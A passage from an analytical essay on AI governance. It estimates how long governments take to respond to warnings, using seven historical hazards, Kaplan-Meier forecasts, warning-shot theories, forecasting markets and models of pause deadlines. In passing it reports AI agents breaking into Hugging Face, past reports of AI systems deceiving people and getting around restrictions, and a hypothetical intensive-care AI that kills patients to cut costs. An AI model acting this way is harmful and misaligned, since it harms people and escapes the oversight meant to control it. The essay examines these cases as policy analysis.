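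Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules limit how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. In food safety, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance about a danger can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules soon, because the reports provide information about the danger. The paper lists fifteen measures that would help provide this information, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

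This answers Newsom well but Narayanan and Kapoor only in part, because their objection counts more against strong rules than weak ones. Reporting rules cost so little that they can be worth adopting even if nobody can say whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%. A limit on capabilities could cost a great deal, so the lack of a reliable probability matters much more.

The European Environment Agency reached a similar position by comparing how much proof different laws require. Under a Swedish law of 1973, officials could restrict a chemical on scientific suspicion alone, while its manufacturer had to prove it safe to a standard close to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal court. Officials can also mistake a lack of research for evidence of safety. Britain identified mad cow disease in 1986 but didn't begin testing whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. Meanwhile, the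 government kept reassuring people that there was no evidence of harm. The tests eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

More research doesn't always make a decision easier. When scientists from more fields studied pollution in North America's Great Lakes, they became less certain which chemicals were to blame. Process rules can also become a way to put off stronger ones, as British tobacco makers' voluntary agreements did. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

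The two sides disagree less about policy than their argument suggests. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others said that costly commitments should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise the article, partly because five of the seventeen had company ties that it didn't list, but both groups wanted a public registry and incident reporting. Bommasani later helped write the California report, and SB 53, which Newsom signed after vetoing the stronger bill, consists mostly of process rules.

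### Will a warning shot be enough?

Much of the hope for stronger rules rests on a warning shot, but people who want such rules disagree about whether one would work. A study of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and recent pandemics proposed five conditions under which a crisis leads to an international agreement:

1. A trusted institution already exists and can bring governments together.
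2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The major governments' interests point the same way.
5. A workable solution is ready.

The break-in at Hugging Face met the second condition, since OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. It partly met the fifth, because governments already had models for safety plans and outside audits. But the damage was too small to alarm many countries, and AI has no international body comparable to the IAEA, so the lack of a treaty fits this account. The conditions are plausible, but the study drew them from a few crises whose outcomes were already known, a weakness shared by the table of seven cases. The study also treats the ozone hole as the event that made the Montreal Protocol possible, a claim the chief American negotiator disputed.

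In 2026, people who want an immediate halt to developing more capable AI published a stricter list. They argue that a useful warning shot has to be likely, shocking, sudden, unexpected and early enough to leave time for a response. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and a suitable policy must be ready.

Even a terrible event might not produce an adequate response. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never find out, just as scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Governments might also respond by buying more AI to develop vaccines. An attack on power or fuel supplies would be easier to trace. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the shutdown that followed caused shortages and panic buying even though nothing was physically damaged. But if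 attacks grow gradually worse, people may get used to them, and companies will offer AI as the defence. The analysis concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. That conclusion depends partly on a high standard for "adequate", which its supporters don't think reporting rules or audits would meet.

One campaigner for a pause in AI development objects that the public must already know how to interpret the event. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients to save money and reduce suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. Some hospitals blame a power cut and others a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. She argues that campaigners therefore have to do the slow work of persuading people first, whether or not a disaster comes.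 The asbestos case supports her argument, since inspectors and doctors saw sick workers for decades without agreeing on what the illness meant.

Early alarms may even make later ones less effective. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, people have already learned to ignore it. False alarms do have this effect, but not always. Researchers had reported AI systems deceiving people and trying to get around restrictions for years before July 2026, and officials in Europe and the United States still took the break-in seriously.

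Others reply that governments don't need a disaster to act. A 2026 essay argues that concern about AI has been growing for more than fifteen years and has risen very fast since the start of 2026. It also argues that people use the wrong reference class. Politicians could wait for disasters from unsafe factories or reactors because their own lives were seldom at stake, but a single AI disaster might kill everyone, including them. If they understood this, the essay argues, they would treat AI as they treat the threat of war.

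The claim that concern is growing rests mainly on the author's own experience, though the backlash that Sledge describes and the bills in Congress also suggest it. Growing concern is also hard to separate from warning shots, because the essay counts the break-in among the less harmful events that can draw attention to the problem. The comparison with war supports early limits on AI less well, because fear of a rival sped up the building of the bomb and not its control.

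## Turning past lags into a forecast for AI

The lags in the seven cases can give a starting estimate of how long the response to AI will take, though they don't show which past hazard AI will most resemble. In *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (June 2013), the essayist Gwern Branwen similarly estimated how long Western governments take to regulate a technology once it works. His estimates were about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 6 for self-driving cars, and more than 5 for high-frequency trading, in which computers trade shares in fractions of a second. He concluded that AI could develop for "half a decade or more" without meaningful political control.

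### How Branwen's estimates have held up

All three figures depend on debatable dates. Hobbyists were already breaking into phone networks in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed its main law against hacking in 1986, about twenty years later. Getting to thirty years requires counting into the 1990s, when courts still treated hackers lightly. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998, but Branwen seems to have counted from 2005, when it began to grow quickly. For cars, he counted from a 2005 race that several robot vehicles finished to a Nevada law of 2011. Branwen distinguished a regulatory lag, the wait for rules on a technology already in use, from a regulatory delay, the wait for permission to use it. The Nevada law ended a delay more than a lag, since Google had lobbied for it in order to test its cars.

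Branwen's trading example also includes a fast response. After American share prices briefly collapsed on May 6, 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission took just over a month to publish rules that paused trading in certain shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. The commission's early changes were quick but narrow, like the Chernobyl treaties, and Branwen thought they did little about high-frequency trading itself.

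His prediction about AI has been partly wrong so far. China had binding rules less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply less than three years after it. The American government went further in June 2026, when it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 went on sale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which went first to a small group of partners (Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

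A government that can suspend AI models has some control over AI. But the suspension applied to one company's models after they were on sale, and no binding rule yet limits how capable a model may be. If "meaningful" control means that kind of limit, Branwen could still turn out to be right. The five years from ChatGPT's release end in November 2027.

### The middle lag

The seven lags from warning to first measure are 3, 4, 5, 15, 18, 28 and 33 years, with a median of 15. The median depends on a few disputable choices. Counting tobacco from the 1939 studies raises it to 18, and counting Finland's carbon tax as the first measure on climate lowers it to 11.

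Even with perfect dates, seven cases give only a rough estimate of the median lag. If they were a random sample of warnings, each lag would be equally likely to fall above or below the true median. The chance that at most one of the seven fell above it, or at most one below, would be 12.5%. The range from the second-shortest lag to the second-longest, here 4 to 28 years, would therefore contain the true median in 87.5% of such samples.

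The lags for the main measures are harder to average because two of the measures don't exist yet. The lags are 3 years for recombinant DNA, 8 for the atomic bomb, 13 for ozone, 59 for tobacco and 101 for asbestos. The two unfinished cases are encryption, at 32 years or more, and climate change, at 47 or more. Dropping them gives a median of 13 years, which is misleadingly low because it excludes two of the slowest responses because they are slow.

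The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of warnings still waiting for a response as time passes. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It includes warnings that have had no response yet, counting each one for as long as it has been observed. Each response reduces the estimated share by a fraction of its current value, equal to one divided by the number of unanswered warnings under observation just before that response.

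| Years after the warning | Event | Cases waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DNA guidelines | 7 | 86% |
| 8 | Manhattan Project | 6 | 71% |
| 13 | Montreal Protocol | 5 | 57% |
| 32 | Encryption leaves the count, unfinished | 4 | 57% |
| 47 | Climate leaves the count, unfinished | 3 | 57% |
| 59 | American tobacco law | 2 | 29% |
| 101 | British asbestos ban | 1 | 0% |

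At 59 years, one of the two remaining cases gets a response, so the share still waiting halves from 57% to 29%. That is the first time the share falls below half, so the estimated median is 59 years, more than four times the median for finished cases alone.

This estimate is fragile too. Four of the seven main measures took, or will take, at least 32 years, so the true median is between 32 and 59 years. If the United States required private companies to replace their encryption in 2027, the encryption lag would end at 33 years and the median would also drop to 33. If we judged the 2009 tobacco law too weak to count, tobacco would become a third unfinished case and the median would rise to 101.

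### From a median to a yearly chance

A forecast for the next few years needs a response rate, the chance per year that a measure arrives if none has arrived so far. If this rate is constant, which is the simplest assumption, it equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median lag. A median of 15 years gives a rate of 4.6% a year. The chance of a response within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.046*t*), or 21% for five years. A median of 59 years gives a rate of 1.2% a year and a five-year chance of about 6%.

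Another estimate of the adoption rate uses every lag instead of just the median. Governments adopted seven first measures over a combined 106 years of waiting, or 6.6% a year, which gives a 28% chance of a first measure within five years. They adopted five main measures over 263 years of waiting, including unfinished cases, or 1.9% a year, which gives a 9% chance of a main measure within five years.

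All these percentages are meant to illustrate the method. Those for a first measure would apply to a new danger that someone warned about today. AI already has first measures, including British public funding and duties imposed by the EU, so the open question for AI is when a main measure will come.

If the rate of response is constant, the choice of starting date, which changed the measured lag for AI from sixty years to two, doesn't affect the forecast. An unanswered warning from sixty years ago is as likely to lead to a response next year as one from three years ago. If the rate changes over time, the starting date matters, and the Kaplan-Meier table can show how much. Of the six past cases that still lacked their main measure after three years, one got it by the eighth year. If the count for AI starts in 2023, that gives a one in six chance of a main measure over the next five years.

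| Warning | Years waited by 2026 | Chance of a main measure in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| The statements of 2023 | 3 | 17% |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 12 | 20% |
| Good, 1965 | 61 | 0% |

The figure of zero is clearly wrong. Only asbestos went more than 61 years without a response, and its ban came in year 101, so there is almost no data to estimate from. The other two figures each depend on one past response, the atomic bomb programme for 2023 and the Montreal Protocol for 2014.

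### The race between response and harm

A slow response matters less if harm is also slow to arrive. Suppose serious harm from AI comes at a constant rate too, with a median of five years (an invented figure). Its yearly rate is then 13.9%, three times the 4.6% rate for a response with a median of 15 years. The chance that the response comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 4.6/(4.6 + 13.9), or 25%.

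A survey gives more realistic figures for harm. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that the event, if it happens, is as likely to come by 2035 as after it. A constant rate of about 4% a year, with a median wait of 18 years, fits the experts' answers fairly well.

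Respondents to the same survey estimated when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Their median answer was a 50% chance by 2030, about four years away. The table combines these waits with the historical ones.

| Median wait for harm | Median wait for the response | Chance the response comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (invented) | 15 years (past first measures) | 25% |
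| 5 years (invented) | 59 years (past main measures) | 8% |
| 18 years (experts) | 15 years (past first measures) | 55% |
| 18 years (experts) | 59 years (past main measures) | 23% |
| 18 years (experts) | 4 years (experts, one restricted release) | 82% |

The answers range from 8% to 82%, depending mostly on what counts as a response. Blocking one release would be much easier than adopting a rule that removes most of the danger, but it would also reduce the danger much less. The forecasters most often expected harm from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a government could block a new model without preventing either.

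The kind of harm matters just as much. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance, by 2050, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At that rate, a main measure with a median wait of 59 years would come before the catastrophe about 85% of the time. That is much better than 23%, but a 15% chance that this catastrophe comes first would be much worse than a high chance that the other harms do.

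Governments could also lose the ability to restrain AI before any disaster occurs. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could cause this, such as the spread of powerful chips and algorithms that need less computing power. A response after that point would be too late to prevent a disaster, even if none had happened yet.

### Other reference classes and the effect of a shock

Like AI, recombinant DNA, ozone and the atomic bomb had few producers. Their median lags were 4 years to a first measure and 8 years to a main one. A median of 8 years means a 35% chance of a main measure within five years, compared with 6% for the full set. These cases resemble AI only partly, and the bomb's main measure was a programme to build it, so 35% is probably too high an estimate for a rule that limits AI.

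Technologies outside the seven cases don't suggest a much shorter lag. The United States passed its first national law on civil aviation in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and Britain regulated flying in 1920. These lags start at an invention, as Branwen's do. Counting from a warning would shorten them, unless someone had warned about aircraft before aircraft existed.

A treaty on AI may also be harder to reach than the successful arms treaties were. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions that affect cooperation between rivals, and judges AI less favourable on most of them. The comparison is qualitative and doesn't give a number of years, but it suggests that the 24 years between Bohr's appeals and the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be an optimistic estimate of how long a treaty on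 AI would take.

A focusing event could raise the response rate. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop where small groups estimated the chance that the United States would limit computing power for AI training by 2025. They put it at 10% without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30% with one. These estimates imply that a catastrophe would multiply the response rate by about 3.4. Applying that multiplier to the rates implied by the historical medians would raise the five-year chance of a first measure from 21% to 54%, and of a main measure from 6% to 18%.

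The multiplier is only the opinion of about five or six people. They also set a low threshold for a moderate catastrophe, counting any disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The record after real disasters is mixed, since Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months but Fukushima led to none. If the Hugging Face break-in did raise the response rate, one of the bills now before Congress is more likely to become law than the historical figures imply, though several months without a new law are not yet much evidence either way.

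### Famous cases and forgotten ones

All these figures come from famous cases, and a long delay may help make a case famous. If a case's chance of becoming famous were proportional to its lag, and the response rate were constant, the median lag among famous cases would be about 2.4 times the median for all warnings. A median of 15 years in the histories would then correspond to about 6 years for all warnings, and the chance of a first measure within five years would be 43% instead of 21%.

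Omitting warnings that nobody heeded and historians forgot creates the opposite bias, making institutions look faster than they were. Adding three sound warnings that had gone unanswered for forty years would raise the median time to a first measure to between 18 and 28 years. Nobody knows how many such warnings exist, and counting them would also require separating them from false warnings, which deserved no response.

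The lags don't fit a constant rate especially well either. A 15-year median implies that about 21% of responses should come within five years, but three of the seven (43%) did. Chance alone would produce at least three about one time in six. Another explanation is that some hazards are harder to act on than others, so a warning that has already waited several years probably concerns a hard one. The response rate would then fall over time, and the constant-rate figures would overstate the chance that an old warning soon gets a response.

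Governments may also respond faster now than they did to past hazards. The asbestos case began before Britain had a health ministry, and modern regulators have better statistics, faster communications and decades of experience with earlier hazards. AI itself could help officials read evidence, test models and draft rules. That would mostly shorten the time spent on research and paperwork. It would do little to speed up ministers who accept the evidence but fear the cost of acting, as British ministers did with tobacco. To make a response more likely to come before harm, AI would also have to speed up governments more than it speeds up AI development. If it halved both waits in the invented race, to 2.5 years for harm and 7.5 for a response, the response would still come first only 25% of the time.

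Counting first measures also treats a weak rule the same as a strong one. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described specific measures in any detail. The documents rarely discussed dangers from several AI systems interacting, yet about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face six months after the study period ended. Hung and colleagues point out that general laws may cover some of these gaps.

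More cases and better measurements would help more than further calculation with these seven. Liu proposes tracking, for each sector, how long incidents take to be reported and how long institutions take to respond. Even good historical data should be only a starting point. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether the American government would lead a project to build advanced AI. They gave the group data on comparable past innovations, then let the members investigate, discuss and make their own estimates.

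### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of American legislation have mostly been pessimistic, and the few that have resolved support that view. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* closed with a crowd forecast of 1% that a law with binding requirements for AI systems or their development would pass before 2026, and none did. The outcome was easy to predict by the time the question closed, so this doesn't show that the same people could forecast five years ahead. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one enacted law by June 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

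Two markets gave much higher odds of action in 2026 than a constant rate of 4.6% a year would suggest, partly because their questions covered rules far weaker than a main measure. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed a 32% chance early in the year of a law restricting the creation, training, use or trade of products based on language models. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed a 26% chance that spring of a new safety requirement on private AI developers or users. By early December, "no" looked likely on both, because Trump's June order was voluntary and the three main bills had not passed.

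The 2023 workshop shows that forecasters can also be too pessimistic. Its participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's order imposed this requirement about six months later, though President Trump revoked it before 2026. The participants also gave a 15% chance to limits on computing power by 2027, and no such limit existed in early December 2026.

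Two days after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, an American directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nearly settled its release question, but the directive didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, and that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary.

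Forecasters expect a long wait for treaties. In 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16% chance that the United States and China would both join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2035. The same question for 2025 had resolved "no". A similar question about signing such a treaty, which usually comes before joining it, stood at 26% for 2030. About a year earlier, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* had put the chance of joining by 2030 at 20%. The drop to 16% may not mean forecasters had become more pessimistic, because even if the chance of joining in any given year stayed the same, having one less year before 2030 would lower the total by almost as much.

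Past treaties give a similar figure. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning, the Kyoto Protocol 18 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 24. A median of 18 years implies a 15% chance of a treaty between late 2025 and the start of 2030, very close to the 16% on Metaculus. The match may be a coincidence. Governments adopted all three treaties, so we can't use them to estimate how often a warning leads to no treaty, and the Kyoto Protocol never bound the United States.

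Few people have forecast whether a response would be good enough. On the same platform, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that governments' policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The answer depends heavily on who decides what is sufficient. AI systems may soon add to this evidence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, as a remaining challenge. How much a warning shot would speed up regulation is also a conditional question.

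### Two models with deadlines

How long governments took to respond to past hazards doesn't establish how quickly they need to respond to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality in which the interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess each change and respond. Safeguards may still work under these conditions, because existing restrictions may cover a new system, or its developer may delay release until new restrictions are ready. The danger grows when developers repeatedly deploy changes before anyone can assess or limit their effects.

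In two papers from November 2026, the economist Li Gan sets deadlines for a response. Both papers start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts in nearly every mental task, and the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Gan treats these numbers as assumptions, not estimates.

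Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so secret work would go faster the later it began. If it began after 24 months, catching up would take 5.7 months.

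The response window is the time needed to catch up, minus any time a government takes to carry out its response. As the window shrinks, each country needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also do verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years, about twice the longest of these.

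Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a single company that must keep its promises to limit the monthly chance of catastrophe to about 1% and to limit its total delay to 12 months so that a rival can't catch up. Without further safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows by the end of development. Meeting that limit would require halving the danger 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed pace of research, even with all the company's computing power devoted to safety.

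The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. One plan for keeping them requires research somewhat more productive than this minimum. The company first works only on safety, then follows its original development schedule. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it needs a smaller share for development and can use more for safety. This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and reduces the value of the company's services to customers over five years by 13%. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the 8% alone should not reassure anyone.

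Both models cover periods of months, but the historical lags lasted years. If the median lag is 15 years, governments have about a 7% chance of adopting a first measure in any given 18 months. The fastest of the seven responses took three years, twice as long as the period of rapid progress in Gan's scenario. Governments have acted within months when they already had a law or draft agreement to use, but even that might be too slow. California took almost four months to sue OpenAI under existing laws, more than half of a 6.9-month window.
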